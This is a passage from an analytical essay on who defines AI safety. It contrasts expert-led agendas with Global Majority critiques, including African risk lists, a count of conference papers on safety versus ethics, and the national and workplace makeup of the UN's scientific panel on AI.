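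The paper's main warning is that if safety becomes everybody's duty, the developers and leading states with the most power to make AI safe may face less pressure to do so. Countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere bear the consequences without comparable control. The paper compares this to climate politics, where critics objected to uniform duties for a problem that countries had contributed to unequally. In response, the UN climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Developing countries may likewise fear that safety requirements will slow their growth. Without early representation, they risk losing both the near-term benefits of AI and a say in its long-term governance.

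Several of the paper's authors, including Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Robert Trager of Oxford, also contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, so the warning does not come from opponents of expert-led work. It draws a distinction that the expert position tends to blur. Unequal power is a good reason to demand more from the few organisations that build advanced AI, but not to give them more say over which harms count.

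### From exposure to priorities

A danger that everyone is exposed to is not necessarily everyone's first priority. Suppose two countries are equally likely to suffer an AI-assisted pandemic. One has several frontier AI companies and can make them test their models. The other has none, but its clinics have started using small models that handle the local language badly. The second country could agree that a pandemic would be far worse and still spend its first million dollars on testing the medical advice these models give, because its money would do the most good there.

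The best reply is that a large enough catastrophe outweighs everything else, since human extinction would also end every clinic and every language. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how soon it might come and how much a given effort would reduce the risk. Technical experts are better placed than others to answer those questions, but they have no comparable advantage in deciding how much present harm people should accept in exchange for a lower risk later, especially when the harm falls on someone else.

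General declarations of agreement also leave priorities open. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a "People-Centered and AI for Good" approach as the broad foundation for a global consensus and call cooperation "the most rational choice". Few governments would object to a principle this broad, but it is compatible with almost any order of priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that when the UN asked for views before its Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This comparison is between kinds of organisation, so it doesn't show whether regions differ.

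### Does a narrow agenda leave room for others?

A defender can accept all this and still argue for a narrow agenda. A research agenda on loss of control need not prevent anyone from studying discrimination, just as a guideline on heart disease does no harm to cancer patients. Other bodies have taken up the broader subjects. The UN panel's preliminary report, for example, covers seven areas, including human rights, the economy and child safety.

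Critics answer that money and testing follow the existing agenda. Some of the best support for this comes from people who favour expert cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues describe reviews like the International AI Safety Report as work that can "establish a scientific basis for research funding and resource allocations". In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, the Singaporean minister says that policymakers' understanding of safety has to lead to workable guardrails, which often means standards, regulations and laws. She also warns that poorly targeted requirements can give citizens a false promise of protection. A rule that covers only the most advanced models could do the same in a country where most people use smaller ones.

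Existing agendas also shape later ones. Song and colleagues explain that the planning committee for the 2025 Singapore Consensus drew its draft from the International AI Safety Report and from research frameworks by, among others, the British institute, the American standards agency NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants then commented on the draft. If none of those organisations had studied a particular harm, someone at the meeting would have had to raise it.

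The Venice proposals include global funds for safety and verification research that would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. They also suggest that states could make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global safety standards, so a country with no part in writing the standards could lose trade by failing to meet them. The UN panel has much less leverage. Its co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

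These funds and penalties are only proposals, so the critics' case is weaker on money than on testing, where the British institute's stated focus already excludes bias.

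## The case that the present definition leaves out Global Majority harms

Whoever defines AI safety also decides which harms count as catastrophe and which count as bias. Critics of the expert position argue that the people who decide this rarely live with the harms classed as bias. An engineer in London, for example, is unlikely to need medical advice in Hausa, or a loan that depends on a credit-scoring system that can't account for informal earnings.

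Two prominent scientists have ranked the existential risk from AI above its present harms. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone in 2023 that AI surpassing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark said the same year that once humans are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quote both and answer that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. That is true of how much present harm is worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction, but not of how severe extinction would be.

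### Being wronged as a knower

One version of this complaint is what philosophers call epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*. Miranda Fricker, who coined the term in 2007, distinguished two kinds. In testimonial injustice, a speaker receives what Fricker calls "a level of credibility reduced by prejudice". *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of an experience, so they can't explain it or others misread it.

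Suppose a Nigerian doctor reports that a model gives dangerous tuberculosis advice in Hausa. If reviewers ignore her because they think little of African research, she suffers testimonial injustice. If they believe her but classify the problem as one of capabilities, because their idea of safety doesn't include it, this is closer to hermeneutical injustice.

The rosters of the main statements can't establish the first kind, testimonial injustice, because they show only who was absent, not whether anyone spoke and was disbelieved out of prejudice. The second kind fits better, since Anthropic did class weak accuracy in low-resource languages as a capability issue. The fit is imperfect, though, because researchers already have terms for such failures, like "quality-of-service disparities", and safety teams have left the concept to another field. Kay and colleagues add the category of access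 injustice, which describes the Hausa case more closely. It covers generative AI making access to knowledge more unequal, for instance between speakers of different languages.

Critics say Fricker herself gave too little credit to Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her.

### The decolonial argument

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) gives a historical explanation of who gets heard. Two of the three researchers worked at DeepMind and the third at Oxford, so the argument came from inside the kind of institution it criticises. Its central term is coloniality, the patterns of power that survive after colonial rule ends. The paper distinguishes metropoles, the centres that set norms, from peripheries, which have less power and contest the centres' authority. Both governments and technology companies can be metropoles.

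They look for these patterns in five areas: automated decision systems, low-paid labelling of training data, the testing of unfinished systems on vulnerable people, AI policymaking, and AI projects for international development. One of their examples of such testing is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They say it tried out its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain, and planned to use them later in American and British campaigns. That order of events fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted after the 2016 American election. Exporting research practices that would be unacceptable at home is known as ethics dumping. Their policy example is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they felt it did not reflect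 their concerns.

In AI safety, engineers speak of a specification problem when a system does something other than what we want it to do. Mohamed and colleagues ask who counts as "we", and they call for discussion of "social safety" alongside technical safety. They also argue that the Asilomar principles, a 2017 set of guidelines that covered autonomous weapons and highly advanced AI, did not recognise that people in conflict zones in developing countries face such dangers first.

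They propose three tactics. Engineers should question their own assumptions as part of technical work. People at the centre of AI development should learn from those at its periphery, as happened when users exposed the limits of a tool for scoring toxic language and its developers improved later releases. Researchers should support communities that can shape or contest AI, such as the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation.

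The theory gives a reason to expect companies to take risks where people have the least protection, but colonial history may not be needed to explain this. Weak data protection law would have attracted Cambridge Analytica even to a country that had never been colonised. Several of the other cases come from rich countries, including a New Zealand child welfare algorithm that initially targeted Māori families and predictive policing in New Orleans. Mohamed and colleagues can treat these communities as peripheries within a metropole, but a theory this flexible is hard to test. They themselves warn that the model can reduce people's lives to "overly-simplified binaries".

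### An African list of risks

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) turns the general complaint into a list of risks and a plan. Most of its 25 authors work for African organisations, including seven at the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa and four at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. Another four are at universities in Britain and Luxembourg, and one works for a Canadian development research funder.

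They take their three headings from the first International AI Safety Report, which they call the field's "gold standard". Under malicious use, they list surveillance, election manipulation, cybercrime, abuse of women and girls, military misuse and dependence on American and Chinese technology. Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that governments will use facial recognition cameras against their opponents. OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts used to write comments and articles intended to influence Ghana's presidential election. Under malfunction, they list unreliable systems and bias. One source they cite found that Meta's moderation algorithm flagged posts incorrectly 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020, while in Ethiopia the company's moderation missed hate speech during the Tigray war. Systemic risks include the loss of call-centre jobs, which Kenya and Ghana have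 tried to attract, and the AI industry's water use and electronic waste.

Nearly everything on an African list therefore fits an official category. That weakens the claim that the mainstream definition excludes these harms, at least for the 2025 edition. The disagreement is more about emphasis and about the second edition, which narrowed its focus to emerging risks.

The same term can also refer to different fears. Under the heading "militarization, abuse and loss of control", Segun and colleagues describe the danger that militants could hijack military systems or use openly available AI for propaganda, not the danger that an AI system could itself escape human direction. Two delegations could therefore agree to prioritize loss of control and then ask for quite different tests.

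The evidence behind the list is uneven. Some examples are about digital technology in general, like a Nigerian government request for power to delete posts on Twitter. Others, like attacks on health workers during the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020, happened before chatbots were widely available. They show that false information can kill in places where people distrust the authorities, but not how much AI adds to the danger.

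Domestic neglect is also part of the problem. Several of the same authors compiled an index that recorded activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries between 2021 and 2023.

Their plan has five parts: a policy approach based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system, and an annual African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years. The early warning system, the most technical proposal, would use language models to monitor social media, messaging and radio for incendiary stories in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo, and other software to look for faked images. Test suites covering at least 25 African languages would measure how well these tools work. Journalists, communities and authorities could then act on the warnings. The system fits uncomfortably with the human rights approach, because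 scanning public conversation across a continent is also surveillance. That approach is presumably meant to restrain the system, but they don't explain how.

### Harms that begin after testing

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) builds its argument on the point that a model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still do damage in use. Orembo, who works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with a cyberattack. Deployment risks come from how it interacts with the institutions that use it and the people it affects. She accepts that model risks are legitimate concerns but argues that international testing covers little else.

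She gives four examples of deployment risk: credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no right of appeal, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. For the last, she cites mistranslations reported in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which rendered antibiotics as insecticides and confused categories of disease. She describes the other three as types of harm, without naming a system or place or giving a number of victims. Mohamed and colleagues name two digital identity systems that have raised human rights concerns, Kenya's Huduma Namba and India's Aadhaar.

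Both examples can reasonably count as safety problems in the broad sense, but they also need different remedies, and better testing would catch only the antibiotic error. A testing institute could find that error in an afternoon with a bilingual pharmacist and a list of drug names. Testing a model would not reveal that a welfare office has no appeals process, because that fault lies in the office.

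Orembo's more original point is that safety rules take certain institutions for granted. A transparency report makes people safer only if journalists read it, a regulator can act on it and a court will hear a complaint. Rules written for countries with these institutions may therefore offer much less protection elsewhere, even when the model and the wording are identical. This argument doesn't depend on any disagreement about values. It also applies to the narrow agenda, since a company's promise to report a dangerous capability is equally useless where nobody can respond.

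### Definitions from five regions

In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a series of commentaries on AI safety and the Global Majority. In *A new writing series*, which introduced it, Okolo (2025) criticized the field for privileging "abstract future scenarios" over harms that people already suffer. Her most practical criticism is that widely used benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, assume knowledge of American law, politics and culture, as TruthfulQA does. She suggests adding exams such as the West African school-leaving certificate, Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. These would measure competence more than safety, but a model that fails the Thai medical exam would be a poor source of medical advice in Thailand.

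The series covers Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Its stated purpose, on Brookings' page *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, is to "counter Western-centric assumptions". But when five of its six contributors met online, they did not agree on an alternative. The transcript, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), records at least three positions on advanced AI.

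Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori student at the University of New South Wales, called the AI safety movement "a form of technological theology" that chases undefined futures while data centres use up water and power in a region where seas are rising. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a broad definition based on social well-being and rights, from which each region would take what it needs. But Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains African safety researchers, gave a definition close to the narrow sense, in which the field aims to prevent harm to society from frontier AI systems, including present risks that could grow.

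Jam Kraprayoon, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, went further in that direction and still made a case for regional expertise. Scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia already employ hundreds of thousands of people, and better AI could help them write convincing messages, clone voices and carry out cyberattacks. Kraprayoon argued that anyone testing how much a model helps criminals should know how these criminals work, and that safeguards have to work in Southeast Asian languages. This is one of the more persuasive arguments for wider participation, because even a reader who cares only about severe risks has reason to accept it.

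The panellists also disagreed about computing power. Ramlal and Kereopa-Yorke wanted countries to have secure access to their own. Ramlal's reason was that sensitive national data shouldn't leave the country, and Kereopa-Yorke's was that generative AI shapes how people see reality. Kraprayoon doubted that every country should spend millions or billions on data centres that may be obsolete by the time they open. He suggested that access to foreign systems, shared more fairly than vaccines were during the pandemic, might serve people better.

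Open models are another point of tension. Chege describes them as a way for African researchers to study safety without building a model from scratch, while Segun and colleagues list them among the tools that extremist groups could exploit. Both can be right, but a rule on releasing models would have to favour one concern over the other.

### A count of conference papers

Silva and Oduro tried to measure whether safety research leaves these harms out. Silva works with Black in AI Safety & Ethics in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and Oduro with the Data & Society Research Institute in New York. They drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were humanity itself. From her argument they derived three expectations about research on racial harm and stated what result would contradict each.

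They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language technology and three cover ethics. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass checked that safety or ethics was a main aim of the paper and recorded its methods, the harms it mentioned and its treatment of race. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

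Safety's share of all papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7%. The two fields rely on different kinds of evidence, as the table shows, though a single paper can use more than one.

| Share of papers that use or mention | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
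| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as a dataset attribute, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, three described the harm in safety terms. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers.

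Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which is awkward for both sides. Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), attacks that probe for weaknesses and alignment training made up 72%. The count understates work on catastrophic risk, because companies and institutes publish much of it outside these conferences. But it does not support the claim that academic researchers neglect discrimination because they are working to prevent extinction.

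### What the coding decided in advance

Each paper could belong to only one class, and Silva and Oduro defined discrimination as ethics. They classed a study of social bias in a language model as ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models. They acknowledge that some of the gap between the two fields follows from these definitions, and they chose the narrow definition of safety because it resembles the one in companies' risk frameworks. To address this, they offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary papers use for racial harm, and where the papers appear.

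The first measure, "eight of 2,182", was bound to be low because the rules excluded most papers on racial bias from the safety class before anyone counted how many safety papers mentioned race. It is still somewhat informative, because the rules allowed bias papers that took certain forms, such as a safety benchmark. None of the 91 papers in the class that evaluate harmful or untrustworthy outputs, a subject defined to include bias, deals substantially with race.

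The figures on harm to people are weaker still. The coding instructions did not count catastrophic risk alone as social harm, so a paper about preventing a deadly pandemic could score as mentioning no harm to people. Ethics papers qualified by being about harm to people, so the gap between 11% and 78% mostly reflects these definitions.

The vocabulary result still partly holds. The model coded vocabulary separately from class, and a second model's coding matched in 96% of cases. Words like "bias" and "fairness" count as ethics vocabulary by definition, but researchers chose to use them in the 254 papers. They could have described racial harm as a safety problem, and almost none did. This may be because safety researchers exclude such work, or because people who study race prefer a field that already welcomes them.

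The finding about where papers are published holds up best, because a conference's name doesn't depend on how anyone codes an abstract. The four big machine learning conferences in the study published 30 of the 254 papers on race, so researchers who attend them rarely encounter that work there. The growth of safety research also holds up, because the same definition applied in every year. So does the scarcity of evidence from people and real use, although part of it has an innocent explanation, since researchers can't audit a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

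A broader definition of safety would change the numbers. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of another team, which counts robustness and explainability as safety. Of 1,882 papers that the other team labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's model labelled 27% as safety and about 10% as ethics. Some of that 10% may be research on discrimination, but nobody has reported how much.

Race is only part of what concerns Global Majority critics. The study has a separate category for papers mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives, which contains 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers, or 1%. Other papers on poorer countries may be in different categories, such as unequal quality of service. Even so, the figure weakens the argument that the definition of safety can stay narrow because ethics researchers will address the harms it leaves out.

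A few papers are stronger evidence against the boundary between safety and ethics than any of the percentages. They found that tools meant to make models safer, such as toxic language filters and alignment training, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers present this as an ethics problem, but engineers who build a safety filter need to know whose speech it wrongly blocks, wherever the research is published.

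### Priority and precision

Defenders of a narrow definition reply that a field responsible for every harm can't set priorities. The African agenda, for example, runs from power cuts that interrupt diagnostic tools to terrorism and electronic waste, without ranking them. A rule also has to specify what a company must do and when. Maia Levy Daniel, the Latin American contributor to the Brookings webinar, argued for the other side, but her evidence supports this reply. Bills in her region use safety broadly to cover bias, transparency and human rights, and she found most of them "very generic", with no details on how to carry them out. The exception was Brazil's bill, which came out of a three-year discussion with interested groups.

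The critics have a good argument that how precisely a harm can be measured has little to do with whether it is catastrophic. Two Hausa speakers with a copy of Nigeria's treatment guidelines can score an answer about tuberculosis, while researchers still argue about how to tell whether a model is scheming. Silva and Oduro also found two companies whose risk frameworks already include discrimination. The chipmaker Nvidia covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee for mandatory review, and the Canadian developer Cohere covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. These examples show that a company can write rules about discrimination, though not that the rules work.

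A broad field can still set priorities among its problems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks, and describes safety work as asking how to prevent any given harm. Hospitals treat both heart attacks and broken wrists, but give heart attacks priority. Ranking harms by severity, likelihood and the number of people affected would probably still put an engineered pandemic near the top. It could also put a common, well-documented failure above a remote one, which is impossible if the definition excludes the common failure. However, none of these critics offers such a ranking, so the objection about priority still counts against their proposals as they stand.

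These researchers also disagree about whether to join the field. Segun and colleagues want African priorities inside the international safety agenda. Kereopa-Yorke said at the webinar that the Global Majority should write its own definition. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". Orembo argues that Africa needs more than "a seat at existing safety tables", because countries that can't produce their own evidence about imported systems will keep depending on someone else's.

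## Representation through governments, and what a count of countries hides

International bodies usually assign seats by country. One person, who may be the government's choice or simply a citizen, represents everyone who lives there. Unlike the Singapore meetings, this system gives every state a claim to a seat, even if it has no AI researchers. The UN's scientific panel on AI has come closest to putting this idea into practice.

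### The case for states

Only governments can turn a definition of safety into law. A doctor in northern Nigeria can show that a model gives dangerous advice in Hausa, but only a government can ban the product or agree on a treaty with other governments. Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments accept scientific bodies they see as responsive to their priorities, while a body with no connection to them may produce findings that policymakers can't use. He negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

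States are also formally equal at the UN. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, has one vote in the General Assembly, as does the United States. But a state that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote. On the day the Assembly appointed the AI panel, it also noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to get back under that limit, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN information office UNRIC.

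One vote still gives a country little influence, so developing countries often negotiate together. Their largest bloc, the Group of 77, has 134 members, more than two thirds of the UN, and usually speaks jointly with China. The negotiations on the panel took eight months, a long time for a mission with only a few diplomats. Kenya's delegation represented the bloc throughout, as the Group of 77 (2025) acknowledged when the resolution passed.

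### What the developing countries asked for

In February 2025 the Group of 77 proposed including governments in the panel, with a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help define the questions and approve the summaries line by line. Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would staff the working groups. The panel could also commission new studies where evidence was missing, particularly for developing countries. A month later the Group of 77 rejected a selection committee and asked for fellowships or training programmes to prepare more people from the Global South.

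Oweke, who took the opposite side, writes that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Some civil society groups shared the North's worry about that influence. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, complained that the bloc's emphasis on the primacy of states left little room for anyone else. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from Oxford, suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 states would approve a slate of experts with no direct ties to government or industry.

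Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, went through several designs for the panel. In the March 2025 version, described in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts and the Assembly would elect a separate advisory committee of 40. By May, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a committee of 20 would appoint all the experts. States would nominate half of that committee, and a new plenary of governments would discuss the panel's work twice a year.

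By June, the draft no longer included the committee or the plenary. Under the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. That phrase stayed in the third draft, disappeared from the fourth and returned in the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The limits on membership also changed.

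| Version (2025) | Governments' nominations | No more than two members per | Disclosure of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision, June | Due consideration | No limit | Encouraged |
| Third revision, June | Due consideration | Nationality | Required |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Not mentioned | Affiliation | Required |
| Final text, 26 August | Due consideration | Nationality or affiliation | Required |

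The bloc got much less than it had asked for. The panel has no plenary of governments, it elects its own officers, and the resolution gives states no power to approve its reports. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country, and the co-chairs hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so the panel had to write its own. Governments therefore have almost no formal influence once the members are appointed, which makes the choice of members very important.

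### Forty members and a contested vote

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates. IISD reported that he recommended 40 of them on 4 February 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel lists criteria including expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. It does not explain how the reviewers weighed these against one another, or how many of the 40 were nominated by a government.

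Eight days later the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the Trump administration also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

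The objection about authority is weak, because the panel can't set rules or even prescribe policy. The other two have some merit. The published criteria leave the reviewers a lot of discretion, and at least one member has close ties to an authoritarian state, as opponents of government nominations had feared. Ukraine abstained over Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, and said that he was managing a leading state-owned bank. His official biography describes a narrower job, managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, but he also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

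The vote was lopsided, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a former employee of the UN's nuclear agency, notes that small island states and smaller African countries were absent more often than others, and suggests that absence often signals quiet dissatisfaction. That may be true, but a small mission may also have had nobody free that day, or have lost its vote because of unpaid dues, and the record doesn't show which. Countries also don't always vote in line with their bloc. The Group of 77 (2026) supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote, yet two of its members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not vote for the list.

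### Counting the members by passport and by workplace

The official list, the United Nations' *Panel Members*, gives one nationality for each person and, in most cases, a workplace. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. (Envoy puts the number of countries at 40, and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, has put it at 33.)

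Of the UN panel's 40 members, 21 are Global Majority nationals if the term covers Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and Asia except Japan, South Korea and Israel. Eight are from Africa, nine from Asia, and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. Excluding China and Singapore lowers the total to 18. No member is from the Pacific islands. The panel still has a far broader mix of nationalities than the International AI Safety Report's writing team. Like that team, its members draft their own report and decide what goes into it.

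The eight African members look rather different when sorted by where they work.

| Member | Nationality | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | University of Pretoria |
| Joyce Nakatumba Nabende | Uganda | Makerere University, Uganda |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg |
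| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University, United States |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zurich, Switzerland |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University, Canada |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | CoastGIS, location not given |

Three of the eight clearly work in Africa, and only two of those three work for an African institution. Four are professors in Europe or North America, though one of them, Bissyandé, also co-founded an AI centre at Joseph Ki-Zerbo University in Burkina Faso. Dramé runs CoastGIS and has a doctorate from University College London, but her biography does not give her location.

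The same pattern appears, less strongly, among all 21 members. Ten work in a Global Majority country, including one at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. Five work only in Europe or North America, and two, Bissyandé and Ressa, have ties to both. The official biographies of the other four don't make clear where they belong. Counted by workplace, the Global Majority has between 10 and 16 of the 40 members.

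The United States gains the most when members are counted by where they work instead of by nationality. It has two nationals on the panel, the maximum allowed, but seven members work there, and Ressa holds a professorship at Columbia University. The limit on affiliations does little to prevent this because it applies to each institution separately. Princeton has two members, counted under Senegal and Latvia, and ETH Zurich has two, counted under Egypt and Germany.

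Some European members also work abroad. Belgium's member teaches in Vienna and Finland's at Cambridge. But none of the 19 members from outside the Global Majority lists a post in a Global Majority country.

### Do two thirds have ties to the Global North?

According to *The Illusion of Inclusion*, more than two thirds of the members, which would be at least 27 people, originate from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. Only 19 members are from outside the Global Majority, even with Russia included, so at least eight of the other 21 would need a second nationality in the Global North. Ressa has one, as a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Envoy names none of the others, and the UN lists only one nationality per person, so the claim is unproven.

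A claim about where people work is easier to defend. Adding the five who work only in Europe or North America, the two with ties to both, and Tadesse, whose employer is American, brings the 19 to 27, just over two thirds. The essay's underlying argument also depends more on workplace than on nationality, because a country can be on the list without any of its universities being represented. The essay's author saw officials from poor countries rise to senior posts at the nuclear agency while their countries still lacked trained scientists, and concludes that this kind of inclusion works through "individual mobility rather than systemic capacity".

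### Who disappears when the state is the unit

Sorting people by nationality is a choice, though it is so familiar that it hardly looks like one. In 2002 the social scientists Andreas Wimmer and Nina Glick Schiller criticised this habit as methodological nationalism, the assumption that society is naturally divided into countries. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) look for the same habit in language models.

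Researchers studied nine peoples who live on both sides of China's border with mainland Southeast Asia, such as the Miao or Hmong. They asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 yes-or-no questions about ties across the border and, separately, open questions about the same facts, in English and Chinese. Another model scored whether each open answer treated the people as belonging to a single nation. This happened in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese ones, often when the model had answered the matching yes-or-no question correctly. As a check, one annotator for each people scored a sample of 144 answers and mostly agreed with the scoring model.

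A committee of nationals can also leave some peoples and language groups unrepresented. The panel has two Chinese members and none from Myanmar, Thailand, Laos or Vietnam. Adding one member from each of those four countries could still leave the Hmong without a representative, because all four could come from the capital and speak the majority language. Hausa speakers live in Niger as well as Nigeria, but only Nigeria has a national on the panel, and a Nigerian member may not know Hausa, since the country has hundreds of languages.

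Researchers who have emigrated also fit poorly into a system of representation by country. A Nigerian lawyer studying in Illinois, like Raji, could be passed over by both governments if Nigeria preferred somebody at home and the United States preferred an American. On the UN panel, however, it seems more common for a researcher to fill one country's place because of her passport while her laboratory, students and funding are in another.

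People who criticise their own governments have the most to fear from a system of state nominations. Ressa faced several criminal cases in the Philippines while Rodrigo Duterte was president. An open call lets someone in that position be considered for the panel without a ministry's nomination, although this doesn't help much if the Secretary-General is reluctant to offend the ministry. This is a good argument for the side that won the negotiation.

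Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar, takes the criticism further in "AI and the Global South: Designing for Other Worlds", a handbook chapter summarised in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021). The term "South" once referred mostly to formerly colonised countries with shared development goals. Scholars have since extended it to marginalised and disenfranchised people wherever they live, so Arun writes of "Souths" in the plural. Some of these Souths are in rich countries, and poor countries have elites who have more in common with people in London than with people in their own countryside.

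A count of countries would, for example, add Ben Kereopa-Yorke, the Māori student who spoke at the Brookings webinar, to the Global North total, whether he was counted under Australia, where he studies, or New Zealand, where Māori are Indigenous. Australia's panel member is a research director at the national science agency. She may well know a good deal about Indigenous concerns, but we can't infer that from her nationality. The official list of panel members doesn't record ethnicity or first language, so nobody can use it to check whether the panel has any Indigenous members.

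Arun's point is persuasive as a description but hard to turn into a rule, because someone would have to decide which Souths exist, who belongs to each and who may speak for them. States have already settled those questions for themselves, though often badly.

### What defenders of national seats can answer

One objection to counting members by workplace is that a researcher abroad may still know their home country well. Bissyandé helped to found a research centre in Burkina Faso while employed in Luxembourg, and a professor at Dalhousie may visit Nigeria every year, follow its politics and speak more freely than a colleague there who is paid by the state. Working at home doesn't guarantee local knowledge either, since a computer scientist in Pretoria may never have visited a rural clinic. Workplace is a better guide than nationality to which institutions gain experience, contacts and prestige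 from a seat, but the only way to find out what members know is to ask them.

A second defence is that the panel never claimed to represent countries. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the *FAQ* states that the panel does not represent any single country or group of countries. Ressa told the Assembly in June 2026 that the members' commitment was to no company, "not even to the countries we're from" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). El-Assady gave a similar impression. UN News (2026) introduced her as an Egyptian national at ETH Zurich, but the concern she described, keeping humans central to decision-making, could have come from a member of any nationality.

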